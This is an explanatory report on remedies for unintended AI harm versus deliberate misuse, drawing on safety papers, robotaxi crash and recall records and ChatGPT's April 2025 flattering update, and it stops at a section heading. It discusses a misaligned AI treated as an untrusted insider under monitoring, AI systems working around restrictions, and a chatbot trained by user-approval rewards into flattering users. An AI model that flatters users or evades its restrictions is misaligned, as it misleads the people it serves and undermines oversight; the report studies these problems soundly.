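# Remedies for Unintended AI Harms and for Deliberate Misuse

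## Why unintended harm and misuse are said to need different remedies

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems sometimes cause harm that nobody wanted, and people sometimes use them to cause harm on purpose. Writers on AI governance, the study of the rules and institutions around AI, often propose a different kind of remedy for each. They usually say that developers find and fix unintended harm through testing, staged release and repeated correction, while audits, regulation and control of access stop deliberate misuse. If they are right, a company or legislature that knows which kind of harm it faces also knows roughly what to do.

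*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) explains how Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, means to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches highly skilled people across a wide range of mental work. In one of its examples, an AI agent (a system that takes actions as well as answering questions) runs a power grid. It has no information that a transmission line needs maintenance, so it overloads the line, burns it out and causes a power cut. In another example, a hacker gets an AI system's help with attacks on critical infrastructure, which could also cause a power cut. The grid's engineers can add the maintenance records, test the system again and expect the repair to hold, but a hacker will look for a way around a fix. Shah and colleagues therefore expect standard safety engineering, such as testing,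 to deal with mistakes like the burnt-out line, and rely on security, monitoring and restrictions on access to deal with the hacker.

### Terms

Unintended harm is harm from an AI system that neither its developer nor its user meant to cause. It can come from careless users as well as faulty systems. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and safety, includes in this category harm from people who unknowingly misuse a system or use it outside its intended scope. Deliberate misuse is the intentional use of an AI system to cause harm. Lawyers also use the term "foreseeable misuse" for use outside the stated purpose that a maker could reasonably have expected, whether or not the user meant harm.

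Staged release means making a system available in steps, by size, place or group of users, and studying each step before the next. Iteration means repeatedly correcting a released system based on what its use reveals. Its bluntest form is a rollback, which replaces the released version with an earlier one. These measures are easier under structured access, where people use a model through a service that the developer runs and never hold the model itself. They are much harder with an open-weight model, whose learned parameters (the "weights") anyone can download, run and alter. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) lists this difficulty as a separate source of risk, since a developer cannot decommission a model that other people have on their own machines.

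Access control is any rule or technical measure that limits who may use a system or what they may do with it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives examples such as disabling the accounts of people engaged in crime and running "know your customer" checks, like those banks use to vet clients.

An audit is an examination of a system or its developer by someone the developer does not control. Some use the word more loosely. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025), which gathered 831 proposed measures from 13 documents, puts internal and external evaluations under a single heading, "testing and auditing". The difference between internal and external evaluation matters a great deal when a developer would rather not find faults, though hardly at all when it wants to find them.

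### The argument step by step

When harm is unintended, the developer has released a system with a fault it does not know about. Testing gives the developer some of the information it lacks, and public use gives it more, because people will put the system into situations that no tester thought of. The developer also wants to act on what it learns, because it never wanted the harm, which drives away customers and damages its reputation. The fault does not change to get around the engineers' fixes. Each correction therefore removes some of the harm permanently, and a developer that repeats this process often enough should end up with a fairly safe system.

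Hardly any of the remedies for unintended harm work against a malicious user, who already knows about the harm and intends it. Such a user learns at most that the method works from a published account of the incident. When the developer blocks one route, the user tries another. A remedy therefore has to take away something the user needs or change what the user stands to gain or lose.

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, illustrate the difference with a standard example from computer networks. Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line and attaches a checksum, a short number that she computes from the message by a public formula. Bob applies the formula to what he receives, and if his number differs from hers, he knows that noise has garbled the text. The checksum does not protect against Eve, who sits on the line and wants to change the message. She can alter the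 text, compute a new checksum with the same formula and send both on, and Bob's check will pass. A longer or more sophisticated checksum would not help, since Eve could compute that too. Alice can instead attach a message authentication code, which she computes with a secret key that only she and Bob hold. Eve can still change the text, but she cannot produce a matching code without the key. This remedy is a simple form of access control because it depends on keeping the key from Eve.

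If a system runs for months without a dangerous error, that is decent evidence about errors that arise by chance under similar conditions, but much weaker evidence about attacks. Shah and colleagues would give the red team (the people who play the attacker) extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the defenses or deliberately loosened safeguards, because a bad actor may put in far more effort than the developer's own testers.

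The argument has gaps, some of which are visible in the same paper. Iteration works only if people can survive the first failure and learn from it. Shah and colleagues treat severe harms separately because nobody can wait to see those happen before choosing a remedy. They leave mistakes outside the paper's scope, expecting that the practices that keep human mistakes from causing severe harm will work about as well on AI mistakes. This expectation is reasonable, but they do not test it, and they concede that the good record so far is partly due to their high threshold for "severe".

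Misalignment is a more awkward case for the simple pairing. Shah and colleagues use the term for cases where an AI system knowingly acts against its developer's intent, with "knowingly" defined broadly enough to include learned biases. The harm is unintended by the definition above, because no human wanted it. Yet they describe the AI system in such a case as an adversary, and they borrow their second line of defense from computer security. They would treat the system as an untrusted insider, limit its access and monitor it. They would therefore apply to an unintended harm the remedies that the simple pairing reserves for misuse.

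Iteration can also help against misuse. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, applies it to safety policy. A central example is the danger that AI could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, which is a form of misuse. Karnofsky argues that a mature science of such risks could take decades, so companies should publish rough commitments of the form "if our model can do this, we will take that precaution", try them out and revise them. Karnofsky also recognizes that governments would find this hard, because each change to a law means another political fight. Karnofsky discloses being married to the president of Anthropic, one of the AI companies in question, and having a financial stake in both Anthropic and OpenAI. A reader may want to discount the enthusiasm for voluntary commitments a little, though the observation about legislatures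 does not depend on it.

### How recent papers sort the measures

Several recent catalogs of AI risks pair unintended harm and misuse with different remedies. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a scheme for auditors, separates intentional attacks from unintentional failures because it treats threat modeling (working out who might attack a system, and how) and quality assurance as different disciplines. Gipiškis and colleagues, who write for people drafting safety standards, come closest to the textbook version of this pairing. They suggest rigorous evaluations, red teaming, guardrails and gradual release to address malfunctions. For intentional misuse, they suggest acceptable-use policies and, for riskier models, customer checks.

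*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) lists much the same measures for intentional harm: customer checks, detection and disruption of malicious use, stronger security, and governance of AI as a dual-use technology, meaning one with both beneficial and harmful applications. More surprisingly, it lists only two measures for unintentional harm, failure analysis after incidents and better accountability mechanisms, and leaves out testing and staged release. Failure analysis supplies the information that the developer lacks, according to the simple argument. Accountability gives the developer a reason to act, which the simple argument takes for granted.

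Other catalogs do not follow this pairing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recommends staged release and access through a developer's service because they leave more options open "in the event of misuse or unexpected harm". Saeri and colleagues tried several ways of grouping their 831 measures, including by the risk each one addresses, but found that more of them fit a scheme based on the stages of a system's life and whether a measure is technical or social. Four of their 13 source documents do not tie measures to particular risks. Engineers and policy writers evidently think about attackers and faults differently, but they use many of the same tools for both.

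### Critch and Russell's six types

The distinction between unintended harm and deliberate misuse is less tidy than it looks, partly because "deliberate" can describe the developer or the user. *TASRA* (2023), by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, helps to separate the two. Critch and Russell set out to classify every way in which AI could harm a whole society. They borrowed the form of a fault tree, which safety engineers use to check that they have covered every possible failure. Their tree is a series of five yes-or-no questions about the technology's creators: whether one group is mainly accountable for it, whether that group expected a major effect on society, whether it expected a substantial risk, whether it intended harm, and whether it was acting for a state. The first "no" ends the series and determines the type of harm, and a "yes" to all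 five gives the last type.

| Type | Which cases belong here | Remedies that Critch and Russell discuss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Diffusion of responsibility | No single group is accountable for the technology | Regulation like that of food and drugs; institutions that watch how many companies' systems interact |
| 2. Bigger than expected | The creators expected no major effect on society | Professional standards; systems that predict and limit their own impact |
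| 3. Worse than expected | The creators expected a large effect but no substantial risk | Better ways of making systems serve users and society; attention to benefit as well as to use |
| 4. Willful indifference | The creators anticipated harm without aiming at it | Outside audits, regulation, industry norms, systems that outsiders can interpret |
| 5. Criminal weaponization | Creators who are not state actors intend harm | Technical blocks on harmful uses |
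| 6. State weaponization | Creators acting for a state intend harm | The same blocks, for states without strong AI laboratories; tools for mediation and shared control |

Audits are the main remedy for type 4, willful indifference, in which a developer knows of a likely harm and lets it happen in pursuit of profit, influence or speed. Critch and Russell illustrate it with a fictional company, X-corp, whose automated experiments show that the user base grows when users create problems for one another that only X-corp's tools can solve. Some employees complain, but the company keeps putting off changes to a profitable strategy. One of them arranges an audit by an outside non-profit. The auditors find no fault because they cannot understand the system and no regulation requires X-corp to make it intelligible, so the company continues as before. Critch and Russell conclude that outside scrutiny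 needs the support of rules and systems that outsiders can understand.

For criminal misuse, Critch and Russell propose a different remedy, which is to build safeguards into the tool itself. Suppose researchers want to release a tool that describes photographs without helping anyone to target or study individuals. They could retrain the tool without pictures of people, but it might learn to describe people anyway. Critch and Russell prefer to add a second, simpler program that checks each picture and rejects the unacceptable ones. The combined code would then be scrambled, a technique known as program obfuscation, so that a hacker cannot remove the check. They acknowledge that the rigorous methods for this were still too inefficient to be practical in 2023. The check is aimed at users and assumes a developer who wants it there, whereas an audit is aimed at a developer who might otherwise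 ignore harm.

The common pairing does not distinguish between these when it prescribes audits and regulation for "deliberate" harm. An audit can affect a hacker only by pushing a developer to act against them. Critch and Russell's tree has a similar problem, because its questions cover creators but not users. In one of their stories, a company generates a large body of artificial hate speech to train a detector, the collection leaks, and people who want to incite hatred reuse its insults. The case falls under type 2, "bigger than expected", because the company did not intend the harm, even though the users deliberately misused the material.

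### A beta test that went well

Critch and Russell tell a story that counts against what looks like the safest part of the argument, the claim that testing and early use will reveal an unintended harm. A company makes a chatbot that helps people talk about stress in their personal lives. It runs a six-month beta test, a trial with a limited group of users before the general release. The users report large benefits and almost never regret talking to the bot. The company then puts an open-source version online, which anyone can download and run offline. It spreads far beyond expectations, until more than half of all people in their twenties use it regularly.

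The bot often advises people to get some distance from whatever is stressing them. One person who hears this may idly think of quitting a job or a degree and then drop the idea. But now whole groups of friends get the same advice, and quitting feels acceptable because the others are thinking of it too. They leave their jobs and colleges together, so unemployment rises and education suffers.

Running the beta test for twelve months with the same kind of users would have produced the same happy reports, because the trial never recruited whole groups of friends and so the cause of the harm was absent. Staged release would have helped only if at least one stage had included groups who knew each other and somebody had measured what they did with their lives as well as how they liked the bot. By the time the trouble showed, the company could no longer fix it through iteration, because it could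 not alter copies that ran offline on other people's computers. Critch and Russell suggest that developers build systems to behave more cautiously as the number of running copies grows, perhaps with human overseers who limit the scope of a trial.

The story shows that a well-meaning developer can test carefully, get honest results and still miss a harm that exists only at scale. Because the story is invented, it is not evidence of how often this happens.

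### Two objections to the split

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, object that sorting risks into accidents and misuse directs attention to the last link in a causal chain. People who think in terms of misuse try to change a malicious person's motives, incentives or access, while those who think in terms of accidents try to make an engineer more patient, competent or careful. Both groups assume that changing one agent would greatly reduce the danger, but often it would not, because anyone else in the same position would face the same pressures. Zwetsloot and Dafoe call for a structural perspective alongside the other two. They compare the problem to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set off the slide. Structural risk has since become the usual name for risk that comes from the incentives and competition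 around a technology rather than from one actor's error or malice.

Their historical example is the European railways before the First World War. One prominent but contested reading is that interlocking timetables forced governments into quick, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilization, which helped cause a war that many participants saw as defensive. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. For AI, they cite the fatal Uber self-driving crash of 2018, before which engineers under pressure to impress had switched off an emergency brake.

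The objection from structural risk arguably supplements the two-way split and leaves its core intact. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say they want to add a perspective, and they do not dispute that attackers adapt to fixes while faulty parts do not. Shah and colleagues accept structural risk as a separate area but set it aside because it often needs new norms or institutions that a single developer cannot supply. The objection does weaken one step of the argument, the assumption that the developer wants to act on what testing reveals. A company that expects to lose the market to a less careful rival may have the information and still not use it. Within one country, regulation and legal liability can change that incentive for all the rivals at once. Regulation, which the simple pairing assigns to misuse, can therefore be the right remedy for a harm nobody intended. This is harder to achieve between countries,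 since no authority stands above the competitors.

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the AI researcher Krueger (2023) argued that both labels misplace blame ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, the danger of human extinction or something comparably bad). Calling a disaster an accident suggests that nobody could have seen it coming, which excuses developers who should have known better and in some cases did, while calling it misuse suggests that someone wanted it to happen. Krueger thought the likelier culprit was a fairly ordinary, somewhat selfish person who accepts a risk to everybody else for a large personal benefit.

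Several commenters did not understand the word "accident" that way. One pointed out that the Boeing 737 MAX crashes were accidents and that people do blame Boeing for them. Another cited the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant. President Carter's commission of inquiry had "accident" in its name, and it assigned plenty of blame in its report. However, another commenter noted that people who work on road safety are giving up the word for much the same reason Krueger gives. A more practical defense of the split was that if somebody tries to seize power with an AI system and loses control of it, the disaster will unfold much like any other accident, whatever that person wanted.

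The commenters are mostly right about the wording, since "unintended" does not mean blameless and is a less loaded word than "accident". But Krueger's point about remedies still holds. The definition of unintended harm covers both the developer who did not know of the risk and the developer who knew and went ahead. The argument for iteration fits only the first case, because in the second the developer already has the information that more testing would provide.

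### How often intent is unclear

All this sorting assumes that someone can tell what people intended. For *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) extracted 1,725 risks from 74 published documents and coded the 1,480 that had enough detail by who or what causes the risk, whether the cause is intentional, and when the risk arises. They coded 35 percent as intentional and 35 percent as unintentional. For the remaining 30 percent, the source documents either did not make the intention clear or described something that could happen both ways, such as an AI system that infringes people's privacy.

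The standard cases of misuse and malfunction are rarer than the even split suggests, and together made up about a third of the total. Risks that humans cause intentionally after release made up 18 percent, and risks that AI systems cause unintentionally after release made up 14 percent. Slattery and colleagues also define an intentional risk as an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, which appears to include an indifferent company that foresees a harm and proceeds. Critch and Russell separate such a company from those who intend harm, so the same conduct can count as intentional under one scheme but not the other.

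These figures count what people have written about, and a risk that many authors mention need not be common or serious. Records of actual events look different. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, lists 560 incidents as unintentional, 416 as intentional and only 12, or about 1 percent, as neither. Intent may be easier to judge after identifiable people have been harmed, or the classification may follow whichever version news reports settle on. The MIT AI Risk Repository website, which uses a language model to classify incidents, reports that the intentional share has been rising. Anyone who has to decide in advance whom to let in must still judge a user's intent, which *A Different Approach to AI Safety* notes is often hard to discern and may shift over time. A customer check when an account is opened cannot detect a plan that the person has not yet made.

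### Five questions for each case

It therefore makes sense to judge a remedy by conditions that an outsider can check, and not by intent alone. This report uses the five questions below to assess the eight cases that follow. None of the works discussed above lists these questions, but each question addresses a step the argument depends on. If the answers to the first three are yes and the answer to the fourth is no, testing and iteration should have worked, whatever people called the harm.

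1. Was the harm visible before or soon after release? Iteration needs something to correct. The advice bot's users were content for six months, and the harm appeared only when half a generation was using it.

2. Could the developer change or withdraw the system? A company that runs a model as a service can replace it for everyone. A company that has published the weights can put out a better version and hope that people switch.

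3. Did the developer have reason to act? Knowledge of a harm is not enough if the harm is profitable or if a pause would hand the market to a rival. Where the reason was missing, the question becomes whether an auditor, a court or a regulator supplied one.

4. Did those causing the harm adapt? This is the difference between the worn transmission line and the hacker. It applies to an AI system that works around its restrictions as much as to a person who does.

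5. Did the remedy fall on the people causing it? An audit bears on the developer, and a customer check bears on the user. Either can miss. A restriction can also land mostly on people who were doing nothing wrong, a problem known as the misuse-use tradeoff: the harm that a restriction prevents, weighed against the legitimate use that it blocks.

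## Robotaxis and staged release under a regulator

Robotaxis, which are taxis that drive themselves, offer better evidence than any other AI product on whether testing, staged release and iteration can deal with unintended harm. American companies must report their robotaxis' crashes, and police records show how often human drivers crash in the same cities. Most of the numbers come from Waymo, the self-driving subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Two older cases, at Uber and at General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, show what happens when the developer's own conduct is the problem.

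### Stages, permits and crash reports

A company usually starts with a safety driver, an employee behind the wheel who is supposed to take over when the software makes a mistake. Once the results look good enough, it removes the safety driver but keeps the cars within a limited area. It then opens the service to the public and adds neighborhoods, freeways and other cities. By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 92 million miles without a driver in Phoenix but fewer than 9 million in Atlanta. They reached San Antonio, Dallas and Houston only in February 2026, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

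States decide how closely permits follow these steps. California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and general deployment, and the state's Public Utilities Commission controls who may carry passengers. In 2017, Texas barred its cities from regulating self-driving cars. Lawmakers later ordered a state authorization scheme, due to start at the end of May 2026. Companies must certify in writing that their cars can obey traffic law and explain how emergency crews should deal with them.

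The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, has required crash reports since 2021 under a Standing General Order. Deadlines depend on how severe the crash was, and each report must cover what happened before, during and after it. The threshold for reporting is low, and Waymo describes it as any physical contact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. But the order covers only crashes, so it doesn't require a company to report a robotaxi that breaks a traffic law without crashing.

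### What Waymo's crash figures show

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its cars had 82 percent fewer crashes that injured anyone, 82 percent fewer that set off an airbag in any vehicle, and 95 percent fewer that caused a serious injury or death. The 95 percent figure is based on about three crashes, compared with 58 expected under the benchmark, so three more crashes would lower it to 90 percent.

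The reduction varies a good deal by type of crash:

| Crashes with any injury | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
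| Following on from another crash | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Nearly half of the remaining injury crashes are rear-end collisions. Presumably other drivers cause many of them, since a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind, but Waymo's totals do not show which vehicle hit the other.

The human benchmark comes from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. It covers only passenger vehicles, leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most. Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. That estimate is national and may not fit these cities, but without the correction the reduction is still about 74 percent. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag crashes or serious injuries.

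A better objection is that the average human driver is a low standard, because the average includes drunk drivers, distracted drivers and people in old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of liability claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Bodily-injury claims were 92 percent lower than for all human drivers and 90 percent lower than for people driving the newest cars, so the age of the cars explains very little of the difference. Waymo's advantage over sober, attentive drivers is probably smaller, but nobody has a comparable figure for them because nobody records how many miles they drive.

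The comparison also doesn't adjust for time of day and includes no driving in snow. Waymo's cars sometimes travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. But airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and the reduction in airbag deployments is similar. Waymo's own staff wrote much of the research, but they used crash reports that outsiders can download. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types across every company that reports under the federal order, which requires no mileage figures. Its results are in the same direction as Waymo's, although the mix of crash types doesn't measure how often crashes happen.

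An earlier Waymo study, cited in the same paper, found 80 percent fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles. The method has changed somewhat since then, but the advantage has evidently held as the distance grew nearly fortyfold. This is good evidence for staged release, at least for harms that happen often enough to be counted.

### How many miles it takes to measure deaths

Deaths are much rarer. If a fleet has the same small chance *p* of a death on every mile, its chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible at 95 percent confidence is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 percent. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of (1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If no event occurs in *n* trials, the true rate may still be as high as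 about 3/*n*.

A fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it at least matches human drivers, assuming a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the American rate in 2013. Waymo's cars probably passed that distance in July 2026, but one death, even if another driver caused it, raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 580 million. Waymo does not publish deaths as a separate category, and it acknowledges that its cars have not driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison. The national rate also includes freeways and country roads, so it is a poor benchmark for a service that runs mostly on city streets.

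A company can measure its injury rate with far less driving than its death rate. Human drivers in Waymo's areas have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, so 800,000 miles without an injury crash would be enough to show that a fleet does no worse. A small fleet in one city can cover that distance, but a company can't learn its death rate until it is already running a large public service.

The calculation also assumes that *p* stays the same, even though iteration keeps changing the software. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases because each release has too few on its own. The average can therefore be good even when one release is bad, and Waymo had a bad release in the autumn of 2025.

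### The school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. Waymo had programmed its cars to stop, and also to avoid blocking buses. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained that a software release dated August 20, 2025, changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes classify itself as an obstruction and drive on to get out of the way.

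Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on September 22. That autumn, a video from Atlanta showed one of its cars going around a bus while children were getting off, and NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17. Waymo's cars were then driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought there had probably been other such incidents.

The Austin school district reviewed past video from its bus cameras and found 20 illegal passes since August. Travis Pickford, the district's assistant police chief, told Fox 7 Austin that its bus drivers had not reported any of them. District officials met with Waymo in November and asked it to keep its cars off the road while children were getting on and off buses. According to Pickford, the company disputed that there was a danger and refused.

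Waymo's engineers had already found the fault in October, and the company had installed an urgent update to fix it across the fleet between November 5 and 17. On December 10 it filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo considered its recent fixes sufficient and still would not suspend service around schools.

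The passes continued. Waymo brought two cars to a four-hour test with seven school buses, and the official who provided the buses told School Transportation News that "another two or three violations" followed. By March 2026 the district had issued 25 tickets at $300 each, and Waymo had paid the $7,500 on time. "The Waymos were not learning," Pickford told The Texas Tribune, adding that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket.

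At least one of the later passes had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but does not regulate, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On January 12, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped correctly for an oncoming school bus. It then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus during that stop. The NTSB's account is preliminary, and the agency has not yet determined a probable cause.

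The November update may therefore have fixed the fault it was written for, in which a car drives off to clear the way for a bus, without stopping the violations. Waymo had linked only 12 citations to that fault, fewer than the district's count of passes. The update does not prevent violations caused by a person misreading a picture of a bus.

Waymo stressed that no collision had resulted, and the district agreed that no car had hit a child. But by the rule of three, 25 passes without a child being struck are not enough on their own to exclude a risk as high as 12 percent per pass. The true risk is surely much lower, since the cars' sensors for detecting pedestrians were still working.

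On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether the remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents the agency identified happened after the software update was supposedly complete, Reuters reported in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The total number of incidents is confidential, according to *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), from the news blog Bot Mutiny. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. If so, the later corrections may have worked even though the first did not, but NHTSA has not yet reached a finding.

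The district was in effect asking Waymo to take the release back a step by limiting when the cars could run until the fix was shown to work. Waymo has imposed such limits for other faults. According to NHTSA, in 2026 it recalled software that could let cars drive into standing water, and it tightened its weather limits while engineers worked on a permanent remedy. It also restricted freeway driving after finding that cars might enter closed construction zones. If Waymo had paused service during school hours, some riders would have missed a trip or taken a human-driven car, with its worse crash record. But the pause would have prevented passes during those hours even when nobody had diagnosed the cause.

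### Uber's disabled brakes

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car with a safety driver struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Zwetsloot and Dafoe trace this crash to pressure on Uber's engineers. In their account, the car detected Herzberg early enough that its emergency brake could have prevented the crash if it had not been disabled. They wrote in February 2019, nine months before the NTSB adopted its final report.

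*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) supports only part of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but it never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. By the time it registered an imminent collision, it could not avoid her within the braking limits Uber had set. Uber had also designed the system not to use emergency braking merely to reduce the force of an impact, and left that to the safety driver. Zwetsloot and Dafoe play down the recognition failure, but it made the lack of emergency braking matter more.

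Uber had separately switched off the collision warning and automatic braking that Volvo builds into the car. Streetsblog USA reported Uber's explanation that Volvo's system was not compatible with its own. That could be true even if the career pressures that Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe also played a part. But the NTSB criticized Uber for removing this protection without fully replacing it, and Uber managed to make Volvo's braking available after the crash.

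With the automatic brakes disabled, stopping the car depended on the safety driver, who was looking down at a phone. The NTSB named this distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Less than five months earlier, Uber had cut the number of safety drivers in each car from two to one, according to Fortune (2019), and the testing unit had no formal safety plan. Uber was nominally still at the cautious first stage of release, but it had removed much of what made that stage safe.

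After the crash, Uber told investigators that its new software would have recognized Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Iteration improved the software, but only after Herzberg had died. An outside examiner could have found the weaknesses in supervision without any crash data by asking for the safety plan. The NTSB listed Arizona's insufficient oversight among the contributing factors and urged NHTSA to require safety self-assessments from companies that test self-driving cars on public roads.

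### Cruise's incomplete reports

The federal reporting order was already in force when a Cruise robotaxi struck a pedestrian in San Francisco on October 2, 2023. Another vehicle had hit her first and thrown her into the robotaxi's path. After striking her, the robotaxi stopped, then moved again and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise filed its one-day and ten-day reports without mentioning the dragging, according to the Products Liability Law Reporter. NHTSA discovered the omission when it watched a video it had requested from the company. The footage California's regulators first received also omitted the dragging because it ended when the car first stopped, according to CleanTechnica's *Cruise And Its Parent Company, General Motors, Must Pay $1.5 Million Penalty*. Cruise maintained that its review was reasonable and in good faith. It corrected the federal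 report the following month and added detail to four others.

After California suspended Cruise's permit, the company stopped driverless service nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars for a software update, Newsday reported. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. The state's Public Utilities Commission had already imposed a further $112,500, according to EVMagz's *NHTSA Fines General Motors' Cruise $1.5 Million for Crash Reporting Violations*. Both penalties were small for a General Motors subsidiary. Losing the permit hurt the company far more because it ended service in Cruise's home city and, in practice, everywhere else.

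### Iteration without compulsory reporting

Cruise had the video from the start, so it could have repaired its software without telling a regulator or anyone else. But a company that keeps a fault secret also decides alone whether its cars stay on the road during the repair, and Cruise stopped its cars only after California stepped in. If Cruise had made the repair secretly, other developers whose cars might make the same mistake would not have learned about the fault.

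Waymo did better, because its own monitoring caught the first school bus incident and its engineers had an update ready in about six weeks. It would probably have done this without any legal duty. Most of the evidence that the update had not ended the problem came from outside the company, through bus cameras, traffic tickets and two federal agencies. Without compulsory reports, outsiders would also have no reliable way to check Waymo's claim of 82 percent fewer injury crashes, and a company with worse results could publish nothing.

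Robotaxis mostly suit iteration when judged by the five questions. Injuries appear early in the crash figures, though illegal passes are recorded only where someone has a camera. Waymo owns all its cars and could update them in under two weeks. Pedestrians and school buses do not change their behavior to defeat a fix, but each new release can introduce a new fault. The developers' reasons to act varied most. Waymo had a good safety record to protect and still refused the pause that the schools wanted, while Uber and Cruise both had reasons to make their technology seem more advanced than it was. Recalls and permits applied to the company that controlled the cars, which was the right target even when a remote worker or a safety driver made the final mistake.

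Reporting works only if it covers the right events and somebody can check the reports, as NHTSA did when it asked Cruise for the video. Under its settlement, Cruise had to report traffic citations and observed violations as well as crashes, and to summarize significant software updates. NHTSA's general order doesn't require other companies to report citations, violations or software updates. If the same terms had applied to Waymo, the agency could have learned of the school bus passes from the company's own reports, without waiting for a video from Atlanta.

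## ChatGPT's flattering update and the lawsuits over users' suicides

Harm from a chatbot is much harder for regulators to count than robotaxi crashes, which leave damage and usually a record, because it can build up over months in a private conversation that the user enjoys. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its chatbot, ChatGPT, flatter users, and withdrew the update within days. That August the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI over their son's suicide, and many similar lawsuits followed. The parents blame ChatGPT's design, while OpenAI blames, among other things, their son's misuse of it. Which explanation a court accepts could decide who pays.

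### What changed in training

The update altered GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company makes such updates. Engineers first train the model on examples of ideal answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, several "reward signals" score each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. One signal might track whether an answer is correct, another whether it is safe, and another whether users like it. The weight given to each signal affects how the finished model behaves.

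The April update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of what ChatGPT remembers about a user. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval makes up a share *w* of the total, the honest answer scores 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w* and the flattering one 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w*. The honest answer scores higher when *w* is below one third, and above that, training favors flattery. OpenAI has not given the real weights,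 but the example shows that a developer can train a flattering chatbot without intending to.

The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. AI researchers call this tendency to please "sycophancy". In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said only that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A critic, in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, called that explanation "paper thin". OpenAI's second account, published a few days later, was longer and much better, and most of what outsiders know about the episode comes from it.

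### The tests that approved it

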